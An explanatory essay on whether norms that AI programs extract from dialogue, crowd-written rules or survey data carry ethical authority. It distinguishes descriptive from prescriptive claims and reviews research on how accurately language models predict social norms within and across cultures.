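# Can Ethical Norms Extracted by Machines Carry Authority, and What Should Human Reviewers Do?

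## What is an extracted norm, and what would it mean for one to have authority?

An extracted norm is a general statement about acceptable conduct that a computer program has written or selected using data such as conversations, forum posts, survey answers or records of which replies people preferred. Researchers build such programs mainly so that AI systems can recognise what people in different cultures find acceptable. The subject is philosophical as well as technical, because a sentence about what a group accepts can look exactly like a sentence about what someone should do.

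According to one extracted norm, it is polite in India to offer guests food and drink even if they decline. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, describe the program that wrote it, which passed short stretches of dialogue to the language model GPT-3 and prompted the model to state the norms at work there. The dialogue in this case came from *Outsourced*, a screen comedy about an American salesman sent to India. Someone packing for a first trip to Delhi could take the sentence in four ways:

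1. People usually do this. Most Indian hosts offer food and drink, and offer again after a refusal.
2. People approve of it. Most Indians think well of a host who behaves this way.
3. The group demands it. A host who takes the first "no" at face value can expect criticism, and bystanders will think the criticism fair.
4. One ought to do it. A host in India has good reason to keep offering, and acts wrongly, or at least less well, by stopping.

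Any of these can hold while another fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) gives several cases. Nearly everyone in some societies brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours, so the habit is common without being a shared rule. Among the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine, hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. They hid because the demand to share was still in force, although the sharing itself had largely stopped. In another study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Groups also follow and enforce some norms that do harm, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, so people can practise, approve of and enforce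 a norm that nobody ought to follow.

Data can be direct evidence of what people do, approve of and demand. A researcher can count second helpings, run a survey, or look for scenes in which somebody scolds a stingy host. None of this directly shows that a host ought to offer food again. Facts can matter to that question. If guests in Delhi often refuse out of shyness while hungry, that seems a reason to ask twice, but only for someone who also thinks hosts should care whether their guests are hungry. This added premise is a bridge premise, which links facts about a group to a conclusion about what to do.

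### Descriptive and prescriptive claims

A descriptive claim about norms is a claim about what people do, approve of or expect. It can be true even if those people are mistaken about right and wrong. A prescriptive claim is a claim about what someone ought to do. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *On Norms In General*, distinguishes description from prescription by comparing laws of nature with laws of the state. Scientists correct a supposed law of nature when nature departs from it, whereas the authorities first try to correct the citizens when they depart from a law of the state.

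The same test works on the guest norm. Suppose a researcher visits a hundred homes in Chennai and finds that most hosts offer once, then drop the subject, and think no worse of others who do the same. The researcher should rewrite the sentence if it was a description, but if it was a prescription, it might be right as written, and the hosts might be wrong to stop after one offer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a normative sense of "morality" from a descriptive one, which covers codes of conduct that a society or group puts forward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* likewise distinguishes what is actually good or bad from what people judge to be so. A dataset of "moral norms" may therefore contain only descriptions of such codes and judgments.

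Norms also differ in where they come from. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term broadly for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions typically keep in place. Legal norms have an identifiable source, someone with the power to issue them, who makes them known and usually attaches a penalty. Social norms are informal. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as the encyclopedia summarises it, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Von Wright's own example of a custom is close to the Indian one. In his country, though not in English-speaking ones, people thank their hosts after a meal, following a rule that nobody issued and that need not have been written down. The community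 disapproves of a member who leaves without thanking the hosts, but may excuse a foreigner.

Moral norms are harder to classify. In the descriptive sense, a moral norm is one that a group treats as binding regardless of what other people do. In the normative sense, it is one that people have reason to follow whether or not any group accepts it. Von Wright's *Norms and Existence*, a later chapter of the same book, treats the existence of a community's customs as contingent, but adds that moral norms do not seem to exist contingently. He leaves open how they do exist. Fung and colleagues introduce their subject with examples of both sorts, saying that it is good to shake hands with an opponent after losing and that it is wrong to hurt a pet. The first norm would lapse if everybody gave up shaking hands, but few people would say that the second would lapse if everybody stopped following it.

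### A norm and the fact that a norm exists

Much of the trouble with extracted norms arises because the same sentence can either create a norm or report one. In *Norms Language and Truth*, also from the 1963 book, von Wright imagines someone answering a question with "You may park your car in front of my house." The speaker may be giving permission, in which case the words create a norm and it would be odd to call them true or false. Or the speaker may be reporting the local parking regulations, in which case the words are true or false depending on whether such a regulation exists. Von Wright calls the proposition that a certain norm exists a norm-proposition. He credits the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with discovering the ambiguity. In 1941, Hedenius separated "genuine" legal sentences, which lay down law, from "spurious" ones, which report it. The logician Goranko (2020) still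 counts the distinction among the fundamental issues in reasoning about norms, and considers it subtle because it often shows only in how speakers use a sentence.

Von Wright also points out that "why?" has a different answer in each case. Why may I park here? Because there is a regulation that permits it. Why is there such a regulation? Now the answer has to mention the aims of whoever made it. A visitor who asks why one should offer food twice in Delhi can likewise get the reply that this is the custom. The reply is perfectly good as far as it goes, and it leaves untouched the question of whether the custom deserves to be followed. (None of this depends on the view that moral norms lack truth. Von Wright says that orders and permissions are neither true nor false, and explicitly declines to discuss the moral case. Someone who thinks "cruelty is wrong" is plainly true can accept the distinction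 too.)

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew a related distinction between two positions a person can take towards a rule. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, illustrates it with the rule that men take off their hats in church. Someone who says "You ought to take off your hat in church" normally speaks from what Hart called the internal point of view, meaning that he accepts the rule as a standard, follows it, and criticises those who do not. Someone who says that Episcopalians accept the rule is describing it from outside, and may not intend to follow it himself.

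For Hart, the internal point of view also distinguishes a rule from a habit. A group has a social rule only when its members treat a pattern of behaviour as a common standard, so that they criticise departures from it and regard that criticism as legitimate. An observer who only records how often people take off their hats will miss this. The observer must also report the members' attitudes, but can do so without sharing them, as Hart did when writing about law. Dialogue is promising material for such a report because people in it reproach one another, make excuses and apologise.

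Hart held that a person can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. As Shapiro stresses, people accept rules out of self-interest, deference to tradition or a wish to do as others do, sometimes while realising that the rules are morally objectionable. So even when a full member of the group sincerely says "you ought to", a listener can infer only that the speaker accepts the rule, not that anyone should accept it.

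The phrases "In India" and "considered polite" give the guest norm the form of an outside report. Most of the program's output may lack such phrases. Fung and colleagues count 1,250 of the roughly 20,500 norms they collected as specific to a culture. Another of their examples, "It's important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak," names no group and attributes the view to nobody. It has the form of a remark made from the internal point of view, although no member of any group made it.

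### How the word "norm" slides

Researchers who study norms also conflate these senses. In *When Are Norms Prescriptive?*, Scharding and Warren (2023) reviewed business ethics research and sorted the norms in it into three types. Behavioural norms are patterns in what members of a group do. Perceptual norms are the group's attitudes about what people should do, including both what it approves of and what it demands. Prescriptive norms set out how people ought to behave, on grounds independent of what the group does or thinks. A British field experiment on late taxpayers illustrates the first two. One message told them that nine out of ten people pay their tax on time, and another that nine out of ten agree that everyone should. Neither message gave a reason why paying is right, which a prescriptive norm would need.

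Scharding and Warren then list 29 cases in which researchers attached an ethical-sounding label, such as "honesty norms" or "personal justice norms", to something descriptive. They classify 21 of these as behavioural, seven as perceptual and one as both. In one case, "misconduct norms" refers to the backdating of stock options, which a researcher tracked across 10,344 firms over fourteen years and which is clearly not a recommendation. The list shows how easily the confusion happens in peer-reviewed work, but not how common it is, because Scharding and Warren picked the cases to illustrate it.

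People without a theory also infer what is moral from what is common or socially desirable. In experiments by Eriksson and colleagues, which Scharding and Warren recount, participants heard either that a made-up activity called "phooshing" was common or that it was socially desirable. They inferred that it was morally appropriate without knowing what it was.

NormSage also mixes what people approve of with what they do. Fung and colleagues contrast the Indian norm, which concerns what people think is polite, with an American one, on which it is "more common" to let guests decline. The American norm describes what people usually do, so both could be true of one country. The program's check on its own output mixes correctness with acceptability, because it prompted GPT-3 to judge whether each candidate was a "correct/acceptable social norm". A single yes or no cannot record both judgments when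 a norm correctly describes what a group enforces but is unacceptable as conduct.

Some philosophers would reply that the line between description and prescription was never sharp. Words like "cruel" and "courageous", which Bernard Williams called thick ethical concepts, describe an action and judge it at once, and "polite" is arguably another. Scharding and Warren accept that there are such words but deny that they settle what to do. They note that honesty sounds like a virtue, yet a manager who honestly answers a relative's question about confidential company strategy may be acting wrongly. A host who keeps pressing wine on a recovering alcoholic may also be acting wrongly, even if he is polite by every local standard. Their answer seems right for present purposes. It shows that we can call an action polite and still ask whether to do it, though not that we can strip the evaluation out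 of "polite".

### Authority, catalogues and systems

Authority here means the standing of a norm or a speaker to give people reason to comply, which is different from being obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) calls a state a de facto authority when its subjects generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. An extracted norm could easily acquire de facto authority if enough travellers or chatbots relied on it. The entry also separates theoretical authority, such as a doctor's, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. A well-tested program might earn theoretical authority on Indian manners. That would give a visitor reason to believe that a custom exists, but any reason to follow it would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from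 the hosts whose custom it is.

A catalogue of norms is a collection of extracted norms that reports what some group accepts, without ranking the norms or settling conflicts between them. An ethical system is a set of norms offered as binding, with a way to decide their scope and exceptions, which norm gives way in a conflict, and how to revise them. NormSage's collection is a catalogue. If an American guest of an Indian family in Ohio declines a second cup of tea, the collection has one norm for India and another for America, but no way to decide between them.

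Fung and colleagues acknowledge that people may take machine-written norms as authoritative. They deny that their own norms form a "universally binding ethical system" and describe the program as a tool for domain experts. A domain expert is a reviewer chosen for knowledge of a culture, a profession, the law or ethics, not an ordinary paid annotator. This leaves open whether extraction can ever yield guidance, so that the family in Ohio would have reason to do something because of what a program found. It also leaves open whether an expert who reads through the list can only make it a more accurate description, or can also help to establish that somebody ought to follow it.

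## How do programs extract norms from data?

People rarely state the norms that everybody around them already knows. A driver who writes an accident report will not explain that cars should stop behind stopped cars, and a host in Delhi does not announce the rule about second offers. Researchers have got round this by inferring norms from behaviour and people's reactions to it, by paying people to write norms down, and by prompting language models to write them. (Programs can also start from recorded preferences, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, which derives a short list of principles to explain why people preferred some replies to others.)

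### Working back from trouble

In the mid-2000s, Kayser and Nouioua, in *About Norms and Causes*, noticed that stories mostly report departures from what is normal. When something goes wrong, the answer to "why did this happen?" often points to the norm somebody broke. They borrow an example from the philosopher J.L. Mackie, in which someone lights a cigarette and causes an explosion. In a house, people will probably blame leaking gas, but in an oil refinery they will blame the smoker, because nobody should smoke there.

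Kayser and Nouioua applied this idea to reports that drivers wrote after accidents. In one, a driver had stopped to let a fire engine through, and the car behind hit him. The method turns the report into logical statements about successive moments, in which car A stops and then car B, which is following it, hits it. One rule requires drivers to keep control of their vehicles, and another assumes that drivers normally do what they must. Together they imply that B was under control and so able to stop. A third rule requires a driver to stop when the car in front stops. B's driver therefore had to stop and could have, but did not, which explains the crash and identifies the norm the driver broke.

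At that point Kayser and Nouioua had analysed 73 reports and written 74 rules, and they were still doing the derivations by hand, which involved value judgements. In another report, a driver swerves to avoid a child who has run into the road, and hits a parked car. The driver arguably lost control, but Kayser and Nouioua rank the norm against harming people above the norm about control, so they trace the accident to the child instead. They also admit that drivers slant their reports to reduce their own blame. This does not bother them much, because they aim to describe the norms that drivers have in mind.

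Later researchers extracted norms from recorded sanctions, meaning punishments or signs of disapproval. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews about fifteen years of this research, much of it on software agents that must learn the rules of a simulated society. One algorithm in the review, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, detects obligations through association rule mining, which finds things that tend to occur together, such as products that shoppers buy on the same trip.

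Obligations are harder to detect than prohibitions because the violation is something that did not happen. When a park keeper shouts at someone for littering, the littering is in the record, but when a waiter shouts at a customer for not tipping, there is no event to find. The algorithm therefore collects the events that came shortly before each sanction and looks for a shared sequence, such as paying and then leaving. It then searches for the same sequence among customers who were not scolded. If those customers paid, tipped and left, tipping becomes a candidate norm. Several candidates usually remain, so even in a simulated restaurant, the agent needs a neighbouring agent that already knows the rules to tell it which candidate is really a norm.

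Learning norms from sanctions also requires someone to break them. Alcaraz points out that an agent that only watches may miss a prohibition if everyone complies with it, while an agent that learns by trial and error has to break norms to find them. Some methods in the review don't use sanctions and instead treat any behaviour that recurs often enough as a potential norm. By Hart's test, these methods will pick up habits as well as rules.

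Language models have much the same difficulty. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer model in a group of models that debate hard exam questions under a hidden, pointless rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others withhold their reasoning and reply only "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of earlier debates largely failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a separate component for inferring norms helped considerably, though unevenly.

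Wynn and colleagues also gave the established members some harmless quirks. In one case the group enforced the use of a certain symbol, but its members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component described the norm as requiring all four. Models that followed the real rule better also copied more quirks, and penalising the copying did not stop it. A program that had to work out Indian manners from the film *Outsourced* alone would have the same problem, since the script does not mark which of a host's actions are customs and which are personal habits.

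Two benchmarks, *SCENE* (2026) and *LoSoNA* (2026), apply the idea to more natural settings by placing a model in a group chat with an unstated local norm. For example, a group of friends might respond to bad news with a joke or a practical suggestion when an outsider would offer sympathy. In *SCENE*, the model can also learn from how the group reacts to its mistakes.

### Paying people to write rules of thumb

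Researchers can collect unstated norms more directly by asking people to state them. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed one-sentence descriptions of situations to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Each rule had to include an action and a judgment of it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The 104,000 situations yielded 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

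The situations came from four sources: 32,000 from the titles of posts on a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 from another Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, 30,000 from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the advice column *Dear Abby*. So about seven in ten came from people airing guilt, conflict or a personal problem. Such accounts are a sensible place to look for norms because they show where norms are broken or disputed, but they must tilt the collection towards matters that people disagree about. Forbes and colleagues also limit the collection's scope to English-speaking cultures in North America.

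For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. Nothing in the dataset determines which rule takes priority. Forbes and colleagues intend this, since they place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies the moral judgments people make, and contrast it with ethics that prescribes how people should act.

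Forbes and colleagues also had workers label the rules and actions on twelve dimensions, including how many people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure people feel, and whether the action is legal. The separate labels are valuable because they allow an action to be morally neutral and still under strong social pressure. However, the figure for agreement is only a worker's guess about other people, not a survey result. The terminology can also mislead, because Forbes and colleagues match legality with prescriptive norms, or "what one ought to do". This report treats the claim that a law forbids something as descriptive, and whether one ought to obey that law as a separate question.

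Because people wrote these rules, the rules are raw material for extraction more than extracted norms. Forbes and colleagues then trained language models on them to write rules for new situations. For relevance, raters gave the best model's output 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3. These new rules generalise from the judgments of many workers, so a model can produce a rule that none of those workers endorsed.

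*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset built on *Social Chemistry 101*. Each worker chose one of three norms and wrote a seven-sentence story around it, in which a character pursues a goal either by a "moral action" that observes the norm or by an "immoral action" that violates it. Emelin and colleagues define a norm as a rule that most people generally observe, and they too say they are studying descriptive morality. Yet they left out entries that were controversial or value-neutral. There are practical reasons to do so, but omitting controversial norms makes a society seem to agree more than it does.

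One of the 12,000 stories starts from the norm that people expect pets to be on a leash. James takes his border collie for a long walk. Keeping her on the leash is labeled moral, and letting her run free is labeled immoral. The norm describes what people expect, and only the labels make it a test of morality. In the immoral version, the dog jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. Workers gave bad actions bad endings so regularly that a classifier with access to an action's consequence could tell moral from immoral actions with 98 to 99% accuracy. A model trained on such stories might learn the empirical claim that breaking a norm usually turns out badly, which is not always true.

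### Prompting a language model: NormSage step by step

Crowd-written rules are slow to collect, and models trained on them do not transfer well to conversation. Fung and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the norms directly from dialogue, without training it for the task. The dialogue totaled about 1.5 million words and word fragments, mostly from Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos, with the rest mainly from television and film. *Outsourced* contributed only 123 turns of dialogue, or about 25 chunks at five lines each. The guest norm from India went through the following steps.

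1. **Labelling the speakers.** The program gives GPT-3 the film's Wikipedia summary, with a prompt to name the culture of each person in it. GPT-3 returns "Todd Anderson: American" and "Puro: Indian".
2. **Writing candidates.** GPT-3 receives these labels, five lines of dialogue and a question about the norms involved. Among its answers is the sentence about offering food and drink to guests in India.
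3. **Checking correctness.** A new prompt contains only the candidate norm and the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?", to be answered with yes or no and a reason. The program computes a score, p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), from the probabilities that GPT-3 assigns to the two words, and drops any norm below 0.7. If "yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "no" of 0.2, the score would be 0.75 and the norm would survive.
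4. **Checking grounding.** GPT-3 now has to classify the dialogue as entailing the norm, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The score is the share of probability that falls on the first two options, and the program drops norms below 0.6.
5. **Removing duplicates.** The program converts each norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards it if its similarity to a norm already in the collection exceeds 0.95.

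A dialogue that contradicts a norm counts as support for including it, which makes sense because a violation can reveal the norm being broken. In another comedy, *Citizen Khan*, the self-declared community leader Mr Khan talks over a property manager, and NormSage derives from this the norm that it is important to listen to others. But the check treats a character who breaks a norm much like one who rejects it, although only the character who breaks it provides evidence that the norm is in force.

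Removing duplicates also discards information about how often each norm appeared. If the guest norm turned up in a hundred different scenes, the collection would still list it once, just like a norm that turned up in a single joke. Frequency would be some evidence that people accept a norm, though not proof.

It is also unclear how much of the guest norm came from the dialogue. Fung and colleagues describe their prompts as drawing on GPT-3's internal knowledge, which it acquired from a huge amount of text. The film may have supplied the norm, as "extracted" suggests, or it may only have prompted GPT-3 to produce something that many travel guides mention. The difference may not matter to a user in Delhi if the norm is accurate, but it matters to anyone checking the evidence, because the five lines on record may not be the real source.

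The prompt's wording also adds assumptions. Because it labels Puro as Indian, GPT-3 is likely to attribute his behaviour to his being Indian, when the explanation could be his region, his class or his wish to please a foreign boss. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish levels of culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese. They also have the program write every norm in English, even those from Chinese conversations, so it has to fit Chinese ideas of politeness into English words.

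### What does "correct/acceptable" mean?

The most serious problem is that the correctness check asks for two judgments but records only one answer. For example, another norm in the collection is that it is not uncommon in Pakistani culture for a bride and groom to first meet on their wedding day. A "yes" might mean that this is not uncommon, or that there is nothing wrong with it.

If GPT-3 treats the question as one about acceptability, the filter can remove a sexist or cruel norm that a group does enforce, or admit a decent-sounding norm that the group does not hold. Both errors would make the catalogue match what GPT-3 rates as good conduct more closely than it matches the group. Fung and colleagues did not test the two readings separately, so nobody knows how often either error occurs. They could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether people in the culture hold the norm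 and whether it is a good norm. *Social Chemistry 101* had separated judgment from agreement three years earlier.

Fung and colleagues used a clearer definition in their human evaluation. They had crowd workers rate norms from 1 to 5, and defined correctness as whether, to the best of the worker's knowledge, people agree that the norm holds true. That definition is about what people accept, but the instructions gave as an example of a correct norm that assigning tasks by expertise leads to better project outcomes. This is a claim about efficiency, and it could be true even in a company where everyone assigns tasks by seniority and approves of doing so.

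On 100 samples of English dialogue, crowd workers rated the full version of NormSage 4.6 for correctness, 4.5 for relevance and 4.2 for insight. GPT-3 without the checks or the added structure scored 2.8 for correctness, and rules retrieved from *Social Chemistry 101* scored 3.9. The checks and the added structure therefore seem to help a good deal, at least in their judgment. Norms from Chinese conversations matched the English ones for correctness, at 4.6, but scored 9.5% lower for insight.

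Fung and colleagues used another test for the norms that name a culture. They took pairs of contradictory norms, hid the names of the cultures, and asked people familiar with both cultures to match each norm to its culture. The annotators were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 73% for African American and white American norms, 82% for American and Indian norms, and 91% for Western and Muslim norms, with the first and last marking the ends of the range. This shows that the norms carry recognisable information about the cultures. But people can recognise a stereotype as easily as an accurate description, and Fung and colleagues warn that some of the norms may be stereotypical.

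GPT-3 both wrote the candidate norms and graded them. To test its grading, Fung and colleagues collected 100 norms, half of which people had labelled correct and half incorrect, and compared GPT-3 with T0pp, a language model about one sixteenth of its size. They measured AUC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct norm higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. T0pp reached 92.0% and GPT-3 reached 85.3%. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to judge its own wording correct. Their experiment cannot confirm this because the two models differ in other ways, but the suspicion is reasonable, and using a different model as the checker would be an easy precaution. They kept GPT-3 partly because raters scored its explanations 4.2 out of 5, against 1.0 for T0pp, but a fluent explanation is not evidence that a verdict is sound.

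### What newer systems changed

Some recent systems replace scripted dialogue with survey data, which at least records what real people say. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) used World Values Survey data for 18 countries. They gave a language model five questions on a topic, along with each country's most popular answers. The model wrote a norm for each question, then condensed these into a more general one. For religion in the United States, one of the initial norms was that the majority of Americans believe in life after death. The condensed version describes what "Americans" believe, without mentioning a majority. It is also doubtful that a belief in heaven is a norm, since it doesn't concern anyone's conduct.

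Wang and colleagues tested the norms by adding them to a model's prompt and checking whether its answers to other survey questions matched the most popular national answers. Their largest model scored 65.55 without norms and 68.24 with them. It scored 66.40 with norms that the model had written from the topic alone, without survey data, so some of the benefit came from what the model already contained. When Wang and colleagues supplied the full ranking of answers, which includes minority views, the score fell to 65.94. They attribute this to noise, but their measure counts the majority answer as correct, so norms that reflect disagreement are unlikely to score well.

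*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses television as its source, but adds the picture and sound, which none of the methods in Alcaraz's review had used. The researchers gave Google's Gemini model 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese shows and had it propose norms relevant to the scene and typical of the culture. "Typical" is a better criterion than "correct/acceptable" because it leaves out whether the norm is good. Three trained annotators from the culture then reviewed every entry. They changed between 18 and 26% of the fields for the American shows, and between 42 and 53% for the Chinese ones. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American entries but only 14.2% of the Chinese. Varimalla and colleagues conclude that fully automatic extraction is risky for cultures that are scarce in the training data. They had first tried having annotators write the norms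 from scratch, but this took too long and there were too many possible norms, so the model's proposals still determined which norms the annotators considered.

In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) address the confusion between description and prescription by labelling norms after extraction. The labels cover, among other things, where a norm applies, whether it concerns dealings between people or between a person and an AI system, and whether its wording is descriptive or prescriptive. The last distinction is hard to draw because, as in von Wright's parking example, the wording often does not settle it. Among their four worked examples, they label as descriptive a norm from Singapore under which one "must" address the eldest in the household politely, and they give two others both labels.

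The biggest change is in how programs use norms after extracting them. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 610 norm statements covering 124 countries and regions. It used Claude to write scenarios in which somebody follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act, and trained a smaller model to recover the norm from the scenario. Because the norm stays the same while the behaviour varies, the model has to learn to distinguish what people do from what the norm requires. When a user sends a question, the smaller model writes the norms that seem relevant and passes them to a second model, which writes the answer.

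On a set of culturally sensitive questions, the share of one small model's answers that reflected at least one of the expected norms rose from 52.4% to 76.8%, as judged by another AI model. The method also improved the answers of all fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tried. NormSage stored its norms in a collection that an expert could inspect. In NormCraft, one program writes a norm and another acts on it before anyone has read it. In one example, a user who wants sunscreen advice also receives recommendations on what to wear.

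## How accurately do extracted norms describe what people think?

The crowd workers who rated NormSage's norms highly for correctness relied on their own impressions. A firmer test is to survey members of a group and measure how closely a language model's answers match theirs.

Researchers running such tests usually have the model produce a number instead of a sentence, because a number is easy to compare with a survey. The results are still relevant to extracted norms, since programs like NormSage draw on what the model learned in training as well as on the conversation being analyzed.

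### Everyday norms in the United States

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

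GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's ratings were further from the averages than that. People had to answer in whole numbers while the model could use decimals, but even with its estimates rounded, GPT-4.5 came closer than 553 of the 555 participants. Strimling and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models. With rounded estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

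The comparison is uneven, however, because the models predicted an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate whistling in an elevator 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant is two points off, while a model that answers 5 gets a perfect score. Yet none of the participants has made a mistake, and they may all know that other people disagree.

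Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are estimating a shared standard more than stating a personal preference. That seems partly right, since somebody who loves singing can still give singing at a job interview a 0. But people's own views can differ from their estimates of what others think, as with the landlords who misjudged each other's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. Strimling and colleagues accept that it would be worth asking people to predict the average too. Their results show that models can predict the average American rating of everyday conduct, typically to within about a point, but not that GPT-4.5 understands manners better than every American in the sample.

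An average can also hide disagreement. If opinion on whistling were split evenly between ratings of 3 and 7, the sentence "Americans find whistling in an elevator neither appropriate nor inappropriate" would match the average but not anyone's actual opinion.

Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. For reading in church, it estimated 2.73, while the participants' average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues think the participants pictured people reading hymns, prayers or scripture, whereas the low estimate would fit reading a novel during the sermon. For mumbling at the movies, the model estimated 1.27 against an actual 4.00, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds negative, even though mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. These explanations are guesses, but the examples show how much context a short phrase can leave out. A rule of thumb like "It is inappropriate to read in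 church" would leave out the same context.

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, tested models on much fuller cases, using 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one, a woman's partner has been seeing a former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. The researchers compared the actions each model recommended or discouraged with the panel's advice. Agreement was higher for conflicts with neighbours and shared living situations than for some other topics. A small model from the French company Mistral agreed with the panel more than GPT-5 did, so a more capable model does not always match local opinion better. But a few radio guests, some of them celebrities, are a much weaker guide to what Danes think than a survey would be.

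### Models tend to make the same mistakes

Checking a model's answer against a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make similar errors. All four models that Strimling and colleagues tested overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the movies, by between 1.5 and 3 points, and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the pair. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors had no linear relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

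Some of this overlap arises because the researchers compared every model with the same survey averages, which contain sampling error. But that error was typically only about 0.3 points, so it probably explains little of the overlap.

Models share errors on other subjects too. The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large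 Language Models* (2025) finds that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

This weakens the case for using a second model to check extracted norms. A second model can avoid the bias that GPT-3 may have shown towards its own wording in NormSage, but it will miss many of the errors that both models share. Agreement among three models about manners in Delhi is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three residents.

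### Differences between societies

The guest norm is specific to India, and Fung and colleagues contrasted it with an American norm, so its accuracy depends on whether models know how societies differ. The evidence for that is much less favourable. Three of the four researchers behind the American test, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, later tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate average ratings in 90 societies, then compared the estimates with a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey.

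They measured two kinds of error, which a small made-up example can illustrate. Suppose people in three societies rate how appropriate it is to sing on a bus, and three models try to predict the averages:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
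| Model 3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but makes them too similar, so its compression is 0.4. Correlation measures whether the model's estimates are higher for societies with higher survey averages, whatever the size of the differences. Model 2 has the right spread but confuses A with B, and Model 3 makes both mistakes.

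The real models also made both errors. Averaged over the 150 scenarios, their compression was between 0.43 and 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, well below Model 3's. Correcting for random noise in the data improved the figures only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54 for compression and between 0.26 and 0.40 for correlation.

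These results are compatible with the American ones. Within a single society, the models were good at predicting which scenarios people find more or less appropriate, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A model can do this well using only the norms that most societies share. Predicting in which societies people object more to singing on a bus requires more specific information.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents, much as in the American test. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5 came closer to a society's averages than 55% of that society's respondents did. In the society where it did worst, it came closer than only 5% of them. The average for the other models ranged from 46% to 82%. The two tests used different scenarios and scales, so these figures are not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 97.8% in the American test, but the gap is large.

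Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. In general, the models did better on behaviour that people might call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. If so, the guest norm might be one of the more accurate ones, since travel guides often discuss hospitality. Accuracy would be lowest for norms that people rarely write about, which are the ones an extraction program would be most useful for finding.

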